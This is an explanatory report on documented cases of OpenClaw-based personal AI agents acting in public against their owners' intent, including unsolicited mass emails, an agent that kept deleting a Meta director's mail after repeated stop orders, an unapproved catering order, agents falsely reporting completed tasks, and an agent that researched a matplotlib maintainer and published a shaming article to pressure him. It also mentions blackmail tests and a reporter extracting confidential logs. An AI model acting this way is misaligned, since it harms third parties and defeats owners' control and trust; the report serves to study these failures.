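# Documented cases of hobbyists' AI agents acting publicly against their owners' intent

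## How personal AI agents run, and what counts as acting against the owner's intent

A personal AI agent is a program in which a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) chooses and carries out actions to complete a task. It can run commands on a computer, send email, post on websites and book appointments. The owner is the individual who sets up the agent and pays for it; many sources call this person the "operator". Since the winter of 2025–26, many people have run such agents as a hobby, on a spare computer or a rented server. Some of these agents have their own accounts and act for hours or days before anyone reads what they did.

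A few personal AI agents have done things in public that their owners had not asked for. One published a personal attack on a software volunteer, others sent mass messages or complained about Wikipedia editors, and one removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. It can be hard to tell whether such an act went against the owner's intent, because the owner may have typed a single sentence, kept the default settings and left the agent running unattended. The answer depends partly on how the software works.

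### The parts of an OpenClaw agent

Many of these agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that the developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It was called Clawdbot until Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, raised trademark concerns, and then Moltbot for a few days. Around the time of the renaming, Scientific American's *OpenClaw* reported that the software had more than 116,000 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers publish and discuss code. By May 2026, it had more than 360,000, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). A star is a kind of bookmark, so the count measures interest rather than the number of running agents.

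OpenClaw contains no language model. The owner picks one from Anthropic, OpenAI or another developer and usually pays by the amount of text it processes. OpenClaw's core is the gateway, a process that runs continuously and passes messages between the model, the owner's chat apps and a set of tools. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, lists tools for sending email, controlling a web browser, managing a calendar, changing files and running commands. To use any outside service, the agent needs a login, either the owner's or one of its own.

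The model retains nothing between sessions, so OpenClaw sends it a set of plain-text files with each new request. SOUL.md describes the agent's character and tone, AGENTS.md holds the operating rules, and MEMORY.md and a folder of daily notes record what happened before. Both the owner and the agent can write in all of them. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* encourages the model to have opinions and to return with "answers, not questions". It also invites the agent to revise the file and asks it to tell the user when it does. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* (2026), the owner opened the files after some time and found SOUL.md mostly unchanged from the template, with a short added section of lessons. The agent had also written a long description of its owner, including a "strategic decision filter" that the owner had never dictated.

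In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week, about 400 sessions each, on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Among agents that differed only in their character file, SOUL.md, the average length of a post or comment ranged from 9 to 261 words, and the rate of disagreeing phrases from 3% to 33%. Among agents that differed only in the model, the ranges were narrower, at 92 to 216 words and 11% to 20%. Some of that contrast comes from the design, since the researchers made the four characters as different as they could and told one to speak rarely. They measured style, and did not establish whether a brash character makes an agent more likely to do things nobody asked for. Still, an owner who writes a SOUL.md is giving instructions, even if it doesn't mention any specific action. The researchers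 did not let their agents edit the file, to prevent the kind of drift that Scott Shambaugh, the software maintainer in the best-known case, had described.

The last part is the timer, which starts scheduled tasks without a new message from the owner. A heartbeat wakes the agent at a fixed interval to check whether anything needs doing. A cron job, named after an old Unix scheduler, wakes it at set times, for instance to write a briefing at seven every morning. Agents can create cron jobs themselves. According to OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks*, these jobs survive a restart and can begin in a fresh session, without the conversation in which the owner set them up. A caveat that the owner gave only in chat may therefore be missing when the job runs.

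### From waking to posting

An owner might write a free program for sorting photographs, give an agent email and GitHub accounts, and type "promote my project". Given how heartbeats worked in early 2026, one cycle would go roughly like this.

1. The timer fires. Every 30 minutes by default (every hour with some Anthropic logins) the gateway sends the model a fixed prompt, which directs it to a checklist named HEARTBEAT.md. The owner could read the checklist beforehand. The agent may have edited it since, however, and if the file is missing the run goes ahead anyway and the model works out what to do.
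2. The gateway loads the character file, the rules and usually the running conversation. An owner who opened the files now would see what the agent had added to them since last week. Nothing prompts the owner to do so.
3. The model picks an action. It finds a forum thread in which someone wants a photo sorter, and drafts a reply. An owner can ask to receive the model's reasoning, but that setting is off by default, and the reasoning arrives with the report at the end of the run, when the reply is already online.
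4. The model calls a tool to publish the reply. Here the software can still stop the act, if the owner has set it to ask for approval.
5. The reply appears under the agent's account, where strangers can read it.
6. The run ends with a report, which the owner may never get. By default, according to OpenClaw's page on heartbeats, the gateway delivered the report to nobody. An owner who had switched delivery on would still miss some of them: when a report began or ended with the code HEARTBEAT_OK, meaning that nothing needed attention, the gateway dropped it if the rest came to 300 characters or fewer. A one-line note about a public post fits easily into 300 characters.
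7. A transcript stays on the owner's disk, and the agent may add a line to its notes, which the next run can build on.

Approval at the fourth step is the strongest of these checks. On 18 April 2026 OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (2026) described running commands without any approval prompt as "now the default host behavior", and OpenClaw's security page presents that default as intentional. But Gruber and Hilgert, who examined a version from early February, describe a component that holds high-risk actions until the owner authorises them, so owners in the February cases did not necessarily have prompts switched off from the start. Even with prompts on, owners may not review every command, because they can put a program on a list of permitted commands. Unless the entry also restricts the arguments, it covers every use of that program. For example, an unrestricted entry for GitHub's command-line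 tool lets the agent use it to post any comment without further approval.

OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* also has a rule against publishing without asking. In its earlier wording, the agent had to ask before sending emails, tweets, public posts and "anything that leaves the machine". The model may or may not follow such instructions, which OpenClaw classes as "soft guidance only". The same file has a "Be Proactive" section, which discourages the agent from reporting every time that nothing needs attention and lists work it may do without asking, including to "commit and push your own changes". This permission conflicts with the rule, because pushing uploads code from the machine, and the code becomes public if the project is public. Steinberger added the proactive section on 22 December 2025, with a note in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* (2025) that new agents should check in two to four times a day.

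Some agents do little when left alone. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts and broad permissions for two weeks. The agents very rarely used the timers to pursue a goal of their own accord. Mostly they came back and asked for detailed instructions, even one that had been told to act autonomously. Scheduled tasks were unreliable at the time, which may explain part of this, though the researchers saw no change after repairs. The Hugging Face owner, however, found that Claude took initiative, while OpenAI's Codex kept asking permission for trivial things. Two of the six laboratory agents also ran on Claude, so the choice of model cannot fully explain the difference. The public cases probably come from the more active agents in a population that is mostly rather passive.

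OpenClaw has since replaced heartbeats with ordinary scheduled jobs. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, first setup now creates a "Proactive check" that normally runs every 30 minutes and sends its result to the owner's direct messages. This partly closes the gap at the sixth step, after the post is online.

### Three relations to the owner's intent

An unrequested public action is one that reaches someone other than the owner and that the owner neither ordered nor approved beforehand. A single email to a stranger counts as public. Wiping the owner's hard disk is worse, but it doesn't count because it reaches no one else. The action doesn't have to be harmful, so a courteous, useful email can qualify.

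Such an act can stand in three relations to what the owner wanted:

- A **broken instruction**: the owner had said not to do this, or had said to ask first.
- An **unforeseen act**: the owner gave a broad brief, the act arguably falls within it, and the owner never had anything like it in mind.
- A **tolerated act**: the owner finds out and lets it stand. This concerns what happens afterwards, so a tolerated act may have begun as a broken instruction or as an unforeseen act.

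In the photo sorter example, if the agent answers the forum question with a link, the owner has seen no draft, but "promote" ordinarily means answers like that. Calling it unrequested would turn every delegated task into an incident. If the agent instead collects 400 addresses from the public records of other projects and emails them all, that is an unforeseen act, because the owner never forbade email but never pictured this. If the owner had typed "no cold emails" the day before, the same messages would break an instruction. If there was no such instruction, and the owner reads about the mailing in the agent's morning summary and does nothing, the mailing becomes a tolerated act. If the agent then sends another 400 messages that night, the second mailing is hard to describe as against the owner's intent.

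The stock rules complicate the question of intent. Under the earlier AGENTS.md, which required the agent to ask before sending any email, all 400 messages broke a written rule. OpenClaw's current *AGENTS.md template* lets the agent do anything the user asked for, including sending emails and posting, and requires it to ask only before public acts "the user did not request". Whether the mailing breaks that rule depends on how broadly one reads "promote". The owner wrote neither version of the rule and may never have opened the file. It seems fairest to count a rule as the owner's instruction only if the owner wrote it, repeated it or clearly relied on it. A stock rule is still relevant to the cause, because it shows that the model acted despite having text against the act in its context.

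The character file, SOUL.md, raises a similar problem. OpenClaw's guide to writing it lists "maintain professionalism at all times" as a bad rule because such rules make an agent bland, but also says that personality is no excuse for sloppiness. An owner who follows this advice and writes a pushy character has less reason to be surprised when the agent sends pushy emails, but may still be surprised by who receives them. If the agent itself added the pushiness to the file, that instruction didn't come from the owner.

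### What falls outside

This report excludes three kinds of incident. In the first, an outsider takes control of the agent, either with a malicious add-on or by prompt injection, which means planting text in an email or web page that the model then treats as an instruction. The agent is then carrying out the outsider's intent, so the incident belongs to computer security. The report includes cases where an agent reacts badly to an ordinary message from a stranger, such as a complaint or a refusal, because nobody was directing the agent.

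The second is a human posing as an agent. This doubt arises mainly with posts on Moltbook. According to *Agents Unleashed*, an overview of the site's first weeks, agents posted in response to their owners' prompts, or simply to the descriptions owners had written in their agents' files. Wilson and colleagues also mention a reported leak in February 2026 of about 1.5 million keys, the credentials that let an agent use the site. Anyone holding such a key could have posted under an agent's name. A startling Moltbook post therefore does not count as a case unless other evidence supports it.

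The third is companies' tests of their own systems. The owner in these tests is an organisation that chose the conditions, often to provoke a failure, and there is rarely any question of what one private person meant by a short instruction.

### Which evidence to trust

Gruber and Hilgert say the investigator's main difficulty is separating what the agent did from what the user "requested, knew, or intended". Investigators can use different kinds of evidence to establish different parts of this.

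Public logs, such as the edit history of a Wikipedia page or the dated changes and comments on a software project, are the strongest evidence because a third party keeps them and anyone can check them. They record what an account did and when, but not whether a model or a person was typing, or what the owner had told the agent beforehand.

Usually the only evidence of what an owner intended is the owner's own testimony, and the owner has an obvious reason to disown an embarrassing act. No log can confirm a claim about a state of mind, such as "I never imagined it would do that", but files can support it. Gruber and Hilgert call session transcripts the richest trace an OpenClaw agent leaves, because they record the conversation, the tool calls and the model's reasoning together. An owner who publishes a full transcript, or dated versions of SOUL.md, is more credible than one who offers only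 a recollection. But the owner keeps these files on their own disk and decides which parts anyone else sees. Running the agent again would not settle a dispute either, since the same input can lead the model to different actions.

The agent's statements about itself are the weakest evidence. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, several agents reported completing tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise. For example, confidential information that one agent said it had deleted was still accessible. An agent's account of its motives is even harder to check. The model generates it afterwards from the text in its context, and asking for an apology tends to produce one whether or not the stated reason had anything to do with the act. Press reports and entries in incident databases are only as reliable as whichever of these sources they use.

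It is not always clear whether an account comes from a person or a model. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a web page from the Northeastern University group behind the experiment, includes a first-person introduction for an agent named Mira, according to which Mira emailed everyone in the lab before anyone told it to stop. A note at the bottom of the page attributes the introductions to "each agent or their collaborators", so the account may be a researcher's recollection or a model's.

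## Unsolicited messages and emails, December 2025 to April 2026

### The thank-you email to Rob Pike

The best-recorded case of agents emailing strangers comes from AI Village, a project run by the nonprofit Sage rather than a hobbyist. Sage gives several AI agents computer access, Google accounts and a group chat, sets them a goal and publishes what they do. On Christmas Day 2025, the goal was "Do random acts of kindness," and an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 began emailing famous programmers to thank them. Its third email went to Rob Pike, who co-created the programming language Go and the text encoding UTF-8.

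Pike had not given the agent his address. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) used the project's transcripts to reconstruct how the agent got it. At 18:37 UTC the agent found the address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which shows the author's email. It typed a subject line and six paragraphs of thanks, and at 18:43 it clicked Send and checked that the count in its Sent folder had gone from 58 to 59. Its session had ended three times during the task, and each time it left a note of what was left to do and started again. Anders Hejlsberg, who works at Microsoft, and Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, had received their emails within the previous half hour. Another agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, thanked The Carpentries, a nonprofit that teaches computing skills to researchers. So the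 idea wasn't peculiar to one model, although the agents share a chat and may have copied each other.

Pike responded with a furious post on the social network Bluesky. It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious* quotes a summary by AI Village that reported "hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers" and complaints from van Rossum and another programmer, Dan Abramov.

The goal did not mention email or name any recipients, so the model chose both, and no software failed. But the organisers had given the agents Gmail and a web browser, and an agent with those tools can do little for a stranger except write to them. In a blog post of 21 November, AI Village had already described how its Claude agents sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists in two weeks. Most contained factual errors or inventions, and most went to addresses that the agents had made up.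 The organisers tolerated that mailing, so it is hard to treat the December emails as a complete surprise, though probably nobody at Sage had pictured Rob Pike as a recipient.

Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, replied to Willison that the organisers had now told the agents, in their prompt and in separate messages, not to send unsolicited email. He thought the emails had wasted little of anyone's time but conceded that "we probably should have made this prompt change sooner". According to AI Village's summary, the agents then started building a prototype in which people could opt in to acts of kindness.

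Willison objected less to the errors than to the agents emailing strangers without human review. At first he also thought a line in the prompt was a poor substitute for removing the email accounts, but he changed his mind when he realised that an agent with unrestricted use of a computer could register a free webmail account. The prompt instruction still only works if the model follows it.

### Chris Boyd's 500 messages

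Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, began experimenting with OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. He first had it compile a news digest and email it to him at 5.30 every morning, which seems to have worked. After he gave the agent access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and sent unwanted messages to other people in his contacts.

Bloomberg Law published the story on 4 February as *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), and The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, carried the full text as *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents*. Boyd blamed the software, which he called "half-baked" and "glued together haphazardly". He concluded, "I realised it wasn't buggy. It was dangerous." He altered OpenClaw's code and applied his own security patches, but did not describe giving it up.

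Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, replied to Bloomberg in general terms and did not explain Boyd's case. He said that the tool and its security were unfinished, and that it was meant for "tech savvy people" who understood the risks of language models. He attributed the main security breaches to users who had not read the guidelines. That explanation doesn't fit Boyd especially well, since he is a software engineer who can patch the code himself and is close to the user Steinberger had in mind.

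Nobody has published a technical cause. Bloomberg's text leaves out what Boyd wanted the agent to do with iMessage, which model it ran on, what the messages contained and how he stopped them. Two explanations seem possible:

- **A loop in the software.** An agent that uses its owner's messaging account posts into the same conversations that it monitors. If the software fails to recognise a message as the agent's own, it passes the message to the model as something new to answer. The answer then triggers another answer. The model might behave sensibly at every step and still produce hundreds of messages.
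- **A choice by the model.** The model may have decided that some task required writing to people, and picked them from the contact list.

The first explanation fits the number of messages to just two people. The second fits the random contacts a little better, though a faulty setting that made the agent answer everyone who wrote in could also explain those. The loop seems more likely for most of the messages. Boyd's decision to change the code is weak evidence of a software fault, because Bloomberg describes his patches as a way to reduce security risks, not as a repair of this fault. A computer scientist quoted in the article warns about prompt injection, but nothing in Boyd's account suggests that an outsider planted instructions in his agent.

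The evidence is thus one man's account to a reputable news organisation, without a transcript. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* wrongly reports that the agent sent more than 500 messages to "random contacts", when most went to one household. Because some messages reached Boyd's wife and other contacts, this still counts as an unrequested public action. There is little doubt that it went against his intent, since hardly anyone would want 500 messages sent to their own phone, but it is still unknown whether the model did anything wrong.

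### How Summer Yue's agent lost an instruction

An incident in a private mailbox in late February has the kind of explanation that Boyd's lacks. Summer Yue, Director of Alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. She had let an OpenClaw agent sort a small test inbox for weeks before giving it her real one. She asked it to "suggest what you would archive or delete" and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent archived or trashed hundreds of emails without showing her a plan.

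Yue said, in an explanation Willison reproduced, that the real inbox was so large that it "triggered compaction", and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The owner's messages, the model's replies and whatever the tools return all take up room in the window, so an agent that reads thousands of emails fills it quickly. When the window is nearly full, OpenClaw compacts the conversation by replacing the older part with a short summary, and the agent continues from that.

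An instruction typed at the start of a job is among the first things to be summarized because it is in the oldest part of the conversation. If the summary omits the words "don't action until I tell you to", nothing alerts the model to the missing condition, so it continues the inbox clean-up that the summary describes. Weeks of success with the test inbox didn't reveal this problem, presumably because the small inbox never filled the context window. According to The Daily Star, other users have complained on GitHub that compaction happened without notice and lost days of an agent's context.

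Where an instruction is given therefore matters as much as its wording. A rule in SOUL.md or AGENTS.md survives compaction because OpenClaw resends those files with each request, but a rule given in chat, as Yue's was, survives only if the summary keeps it. After the incident, the agent reported that it had written a hard rule into its memory requiring it to show the plan and get explicit approval before acting.

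Lost text may not be the whole cause, however. Even without the prohibition, Yue's request would have been to "suggest what you would archive or delete", which doesn't give permission to delete anything. Either the summary also misdescribed the task, or something else led the model to act. When a user on X suggested that instructions to be proactive were to blame, Yue answered that she had already deleted all the ones she could find. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes the rest of her answer: "Maybe I missed something, that's the part I haven't figured out yet."

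Compaction doesn't readily explain the failed attempts to stop the agent either. Yue's screenshots show that she wrote "Do not do that" at 6.01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6.03. The agent kept issuing commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Her messages were only minutes old, so the summary is unlikely to have omitted them. The software may have held them back until the current run finished, which would be a design flaw, or the model may have received them and carried on, which would be a worse sign about the model. The screenshots are consistent with both explanations. Yue could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it to shut down its processes.

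Afterwards she asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act without approval. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This is almost no evidence about the cause, because her question had just restated the rule, which put it in the model's context whether or not it had been there during the deletions. So the reply doesn't disprove her diagnosis that the agent had lost the instruction, even though, taken literally, it means the agent knowingly broke the rule.

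When asked on X whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails or had made a rookie mistake, Yue said it was a mistake and that she had grown overconfident after the weeks with the test inbox. All published accounts derive from her posts. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) dates the incident to 23 February and cites a single news article about the posts. The entry describes the agent as having attempted to delete emails, but the agent itself wrote that it had been trashing and archiving hundreds. Still, the screenshots support the main events, and Yue, a director of alignment, had little to gain by inventing the story.

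The agent broke an instruction, but the emails were Yue's own and no one else received anything, so this was not an unrequested public action. The same mechanism would apply if an owner typed "draft the replies but don't send them" and then gave the agent a large enough mailbox. There is no sign that it played any part in Boyd's case.

### Jack Luo's dating profile

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student and startup founder in California, gave his agent few instructions. He wanted to explore what OpenClaw could do, so he told the agent to join Moltbook, the social network for agents, and other platforms. It joined MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners on their owners' behalf, wrote a profile of Luo and began screening potential dates. The news agency AFP reported the case in an article that The Star ran as *Hot bots* (2026).

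The profile described Luo as someone who would build you a custom AI tool "just because you mentioned a problem" and then take you on a midnight ride to see the city lights. Luo told AFP that he was looking for love, but the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am, authentically". He seems to have been more bemused than angry. He had not yet got a match, which suggests the profile was still up when AFP spoke to him.

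This is an almost pure example of an unforeseen act, because Luo had never considered that the agent might join a dating site. "Other platforms" includes dating sites if read literally, and Moltbook was in the news that month, so a site with a similar name, built for the same agents, was an easy next step for the model. The software worked as it should. The fault, if there was one, was that the model treated a dating profile like an account on a forum for agents, whereas a cautious human assistant would have asked first because a dating profile implies something about a person's private life.

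The account is Luo's own, and his part in the sign-up is a little uncertain. AFP also found a popular profile on the site that used photographs of June Chong, a Malaysian model who had no agent and had not given consent. Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thought someone had probably created it by linking an agent to a fake X account. If profiles generally depend on a linked account, Luo may have connected one for his agent at some point without considering the consequences. If Chun is right about Chong's case, a person used an agent to impersonate her, and the agent presumably did what its owner intended.

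### Emails the owner may have wanted

The same difficulty is greater with an agent that called itself Kai Gritun. In February 2026 it emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains the JavaScript database PouchDB. The agent introduced itself as "an autonomous AI agent", mentioned code that OpenClaw had accepted from it, and offered to work on open issues in PouchDB or Lawson's other projects, starting small "to prove quality".

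Lawson also works for Socket, a company that sells security tools for software developers, and Socket investigated the sender. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reported Socket's finding that the Kai Gritun account on GitHub was created on 1 February. Within days it had opened 103 pull requests (proposed code changes) across 95 projects, 22 of which had accepted some of its work. The account's profile advertised paid help with setting up and running OpenClaw but did not mention that an AI was behind the account.

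No owner has come forward, so the owner's instructions and reaction are unknown. Socket called the activity "reputation farming", meaning that the account was collecting accepted contributions to look trustworthy. The company worried that somebody could later exploit that trust to slip malicious code into an important project. Socket has a commercial interest in raising such concerns, but it acknowledged that the contributions had been harmless and had passed human review. The advertisement is better evidence of intent than the security argument, because somebody who sells OpenClaw services has an obvious use for an agent that gets its name into well-known projects and writes polite emails about it. The owner may have only said something like "contribute to open source", and the model may have added the emails, or even the paid services, on its own. But there is no evidence for that, and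 it would be a mistake to count Kai Gritun as an agent that acted against its owner's intent.

Whether an agent's owner wanted a report sent may not matter much to the maintainers who receive it. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) described volunteers whose inboxes were filling with security reports from autonomous agents that often lacked specifics. A volunteer has to read such a report before finding out that it is worthless.

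Some owners do use agents to send cold emails. Julien Danjou's *An AI Agent Emailed Me* describes one from "Elif", promoting a tool that scores incoming pull requests. Danjou, whose own company works in the same area, found the pitch thoughtful and replied. When he asked how many customers the product had, Elif answered that there were none yet and disclosed that it was an AI agent operated by Lee, an AI researcher in Arizona. Elif's job was apparently to find customers. Although Danjou had not asked for the email, Lee had presumably set up the agent to send such emails, so it was probably not acting against its owner's intent.

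The last case of this period involves both wanted emails and at least one act that nobody had approved. Khubair Nazir, a 19-year-old student at Manchester Metropolitan University, ran a project in which seven agents, overseen by three people, organised a technology meetup. The lead agent, Gaskell, ran on OpenClaw with an Anthropic model. The event's website, OpenClaw Manchester (2026), billed the evening of 1 April at a city-centre hotel as "organised and co-ordinated entirely by Gaskell". Before the event, Gaskell emailed journalists to offer them the story. One of them, a reporter at the news site Semafor, wrote about the exchange in *how i jailbroke an ai agent*.

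The students almost certainly wanted the pitches themselves, since an event organised by an agent gets attention mainly for that reason. It is less clear that they wanted Gaskell to handle the pitches as it did. It offered the same "exclusive" to several reporters. When the Semafor reporter asked who else it had contacted, it refused to say, on the ground that media lists were confidential. But when the reporter then asked for the raw logs of its actions, Gaskell sent them, including the names of the other reporters and some of its correspondence with them. The exchange was not quite an ordinary one, because the reporter had set out to test the agent.

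According to the material Gaskell handed over, another of the seven agents had placed a £1,426 catering order without approval and lost its email access as a result. If this happened as described, it was an unrequested public action, because the order went to an outside business and incurred a bill. The source is an agent's output, which is weak evidence, although the reporter also spoke to Nazir and recorded no denial. Removing the agent's email access was a firmer response than Binksmith's change of prompt, but it came after the order and applied to only one of the seven agents.

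The event's website thanks three sponsors, including the hotel, but does not make clear whether Gaskell or one of the students approached them. Nazir told Semafor that he was still experimenting. He thought the technology was great but very new, and complained that "the context window is so small" and that the agents could not tell a public conversation from a private one. Yue's agent ran into the first of these limits. Gaskell's release of the logs looks more like the second, because it had correctly called the list confidential only a few messages earlier.

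## The attack on a matplotlib maintainer, February 2026

Like Kai Gritun, the agent in the best-known case offered unsolicited code to open-source projects. It called itself MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw and used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun. Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026) dates the account to 31 January 2026, one day before Kai Gritun's. On its blog, the agent introduced itself as "a scientific coding specialist".

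On 10 February the agent sent a pull request to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Volunteers maintain the library, which has about 130 million downloads a month. One of them, Scott Shambaugh, closed the request, and within hours the agent had published an article attacking him by name. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts under that title, Shambaugh (2026) called the article an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The agent's owner, who has stayed anonymous, later denied ordering the article or reading it before it went online.

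### What the code change did

The pull request, number 31132, responded to a note on matplotlib's GitHub page that proposed a faster way to combine lists of numbers. To draw a chart of three points with x values 1, 2, 3 and y values 4, 5, 6, matplotlib needs a table with one point in each row. The function np.column_stack, from the numerical library NumPy, builds that table by writing the numbers to memory in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6. The replacement, np.vstack().T, copies 1, 2, 3 as one block and 4, 5, 6 as another, which is usually faster than alternating between the lists. The ".T" then swaps rows and columns to give a table with the same values. This takes almost no time because NumPy leaves the numbers where they are and only changes how it reads them.

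Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), one of the agent's blog posts, reports that the operation took 13.18 microseconds instead of 20.63, a 36% reduction.

The two methods are interchangeable only when the inputs are simple lists. According to Rathbun's *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), the agent first ignored this and wrote a script that replaced all 52 uses of column_stack across 20 files. Matplotlib's automatic tests failed almost immediately. In the agent's example, the code joined a list of 19 numbers to a table with 19 rows and three columns, which vstack cannot do. The agent then cut the change to nine replacements in four files, and the tests passed. By the time of the dispute, it described the change as three replacements in three files.

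The same blog post contains a mistake that the agent did not notice. It gives vstack().T as a safe replacement for column_stack when joining two tables, but column_stack puts the tables side by side, while vstack().T puts one under the other and then swaps the rows and columns, so the numbers end up in different places. Nothing suggests that this mistake reached the final code, but a maintainer reviewing even a three-line change would have to check for it.

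### Why Shambaugh closed the request

Shambaugh wrote in his closing comment that the account's website described an OpenClaw agent and that "this issue is intended for human contributors". Matplotlib labels some easy tasks, including this one, "good first issue" so that beginners can learn how to work with the project. In his second post, Shambaugh explained that he had found the speed-up himself and had spent more time describing and benchmarking it than he would have needed to make the change.

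The project also had a general rule that any new code needed a human in the loop who could show that they understood the change. As Fuqua points out in *The Agentic Smack-Down*, a contributor may still use AI if a person reviews the code before submitting it. The agent's owner could therefore have satisfied the general rule by reading three short edits and taking responsibility for them, though that would still have taken a task meant for a beginner.

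Sources differ on how soon Shambaugh acted. The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) says he closed the pull request on Tuesday 10 February, while Mossdorf's *WTF*, on the German site heise, says Wednesday. Both may be right, since late Tuesday in America is already Wednesday in Germany. Moth's secondhand account, *An AI Agent Got Its Code Rejected*, says the request was open for less than 40 minutes. The agent wrote that two hours passed between the submission and the public fight. Shambaugh's analysis of the account's GitHub activity gives a firmer upper limit of eight hours, because the pull request and the attack fell within one unbroken stretch of activity and the attack came eight hours after the stretch began.

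The agent was right that nobody had reviewed the code on its technical merits before the pull request was closed. The maintainers discussed the idea afterwards and decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worthwhile. Shambaugh concluded that they would not have accepted the code anyway.

A reader of Shambaugh's blog objected that this was inconsistent with offering the task to newcomers, because a human beginner would also have been annoyed by the wasted work. The reader thought Shambaugh could have avoided the dispute by rejecting the change on performance grounds. The first point is fair and suggests that the maintainers should have settled the technical question before they advertised the task. But Shambaugh could not have given performance as his reason at the time, because the maintainers reached that conclusion only later. A human beginner would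 also have learned something from the discussion, which was the purpose of the label.

### The attack post

The agent's article, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", was about 1,100 words long. Rathbun's account lists the commands the agent used to prepare and publish it, most of them for the GitHub command-line tool that programmers use to submit code. The agent looked up Shambaugh's profile, searched for the issues and pull requests he had opened in matplotlib, and found at least seven accepted changes that improved performance. According to Shambaugh, it also searched the wider internet for personal information about him.

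Then the agent uploaded the article to its website and posted a link in the pull request discussion. The first link was wrong, so it deleted the comment and posted another. "Judge the code, not the coder," it wrote there. "Your prejudice is hurting Matplotlib."

The agent's main argument was that Shambaugh was a hypocrite, because he had got his own 25% speed-up into matplotlib but closed the agent's 36% one. The two percentages refer to different pieces of code, and neither measures how much faster matplotlib as a whole would run. A large percentage improvement to code that takes a few microseconds may matter less than a small one to a slow operation. Shambaugh had also found the 36% improvement himself, described the solution and run the benchmarks before the agent sent any code.

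Other claims were false or had no support:

- **Who made the decision.** The agent wrote that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors". In fact he was applying a project policy, and the policy allowed code written with AI if a person took responsibility for it.
- **Why he made it.** The agent claimed that its code had "threatened" him, that he feared for his own value as a programmer and that he was protecting a "little fiefdom". It had no evidence about his state of mind. What it could have read on GitHub points the other way, because someone guarding performance work for himself would hardly write up an improvement and leave it for a newcomer.

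Shambaugh says that the article also presented invented details as fact, though he does not list them.

The agent framed the refusal as discrimination. Matplotlib's rule is about who checks the code and who is responsible for it, and there are practical reasons for it, such as volunteers' limited time. The agent ignored those reasons and treated AI agents as victims of prejudice. In that view, a maintainer who defends the rule only confirms the accusation. The agent also called on readers to take sides, asking whether "gatekeepers like Scott Shambaugh" should decide who gets to contribute.

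This put pressure on him in several ways. His name was in the title, so anyone searching for him might find the article. His colleagues would see the link in the pull request. The agent also used what it had learned about his life to argue that he was "better than this", implying that he could redeem himself by changing his mind.

In *Two Hours of War*, published the same day, the agent called the article a "counterattack" and a "takedown". It planned to watch whether Shambaugh responded or doubled down, to consider appealing to other maintainers, and to record future incidents to "build a case for AI contributor rights". It listed "Research is weaponizable" as one of its lessons.

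Shambaugh described this in security jargon as an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper". The supply chain is the set of libraries that other software depends on, so someone who can bully a maintainer into accepting code can get that code onto many computers. The description fits the target and the method, although the code was harmless and Shambaugh did not give in.

Shambaugh's comparison with blackmail is less convincing. He cited tests by Anthropic in which AI models threatened to reveal an extramarital affair to avoid being shut down. A blackmailer threatens to release damaging information unless a demand is met. This agent had no secret and made no threat before it published, so its act was closer to public shaming. Shambaugh worried more about what a similar agent could do to someone who did have something to hide, and the matplotlib case provides little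 evidence about that either way. It does show that an agent could collect information about a named person and use it against them in a few hours.

### Replies and an apology

The other maintainers saw the link soon after it appeared. Jody Klymak wrote, "AI agents are now doing personal takedowns. What a world." Tim Hoffmann replied at more length, explaining what the beginners' tasks were for and asking the agent to respect the project's AI policy. "Agents change the cost balance between generating and reviewing code," he wrote as his main argument. An agent can produce any number of pull requests with little effort, but a few volunteers still have to read each one. This is a better reply to "judge the code, not the coder" than any defence of Shambaugh's character, because judging the code takes most of the work.

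Shambaugh then wrote the agent a long reply. He offered it "grace" and hoped for the same in return, but called the article "a wholly inappropriate response to having a PR closed". He said such personal attacks would normally lead to an immediate ban, but he held off to see how this unusual situation developed. He said that if the agent disagreed with a decision, it should have begun by asking for an explanation. He also held whoever had deployed the agent responsible for its conduct.

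Shambaugh explained the project's etiquette to the agent mostly for the benefit of future agents that would read the page. An agent that opens the discussion before sending code will at least have the project's norms in its context. But the discussion of the original task already explained why the maintainers were reserving that task for people, and this agent sent its code anyway.

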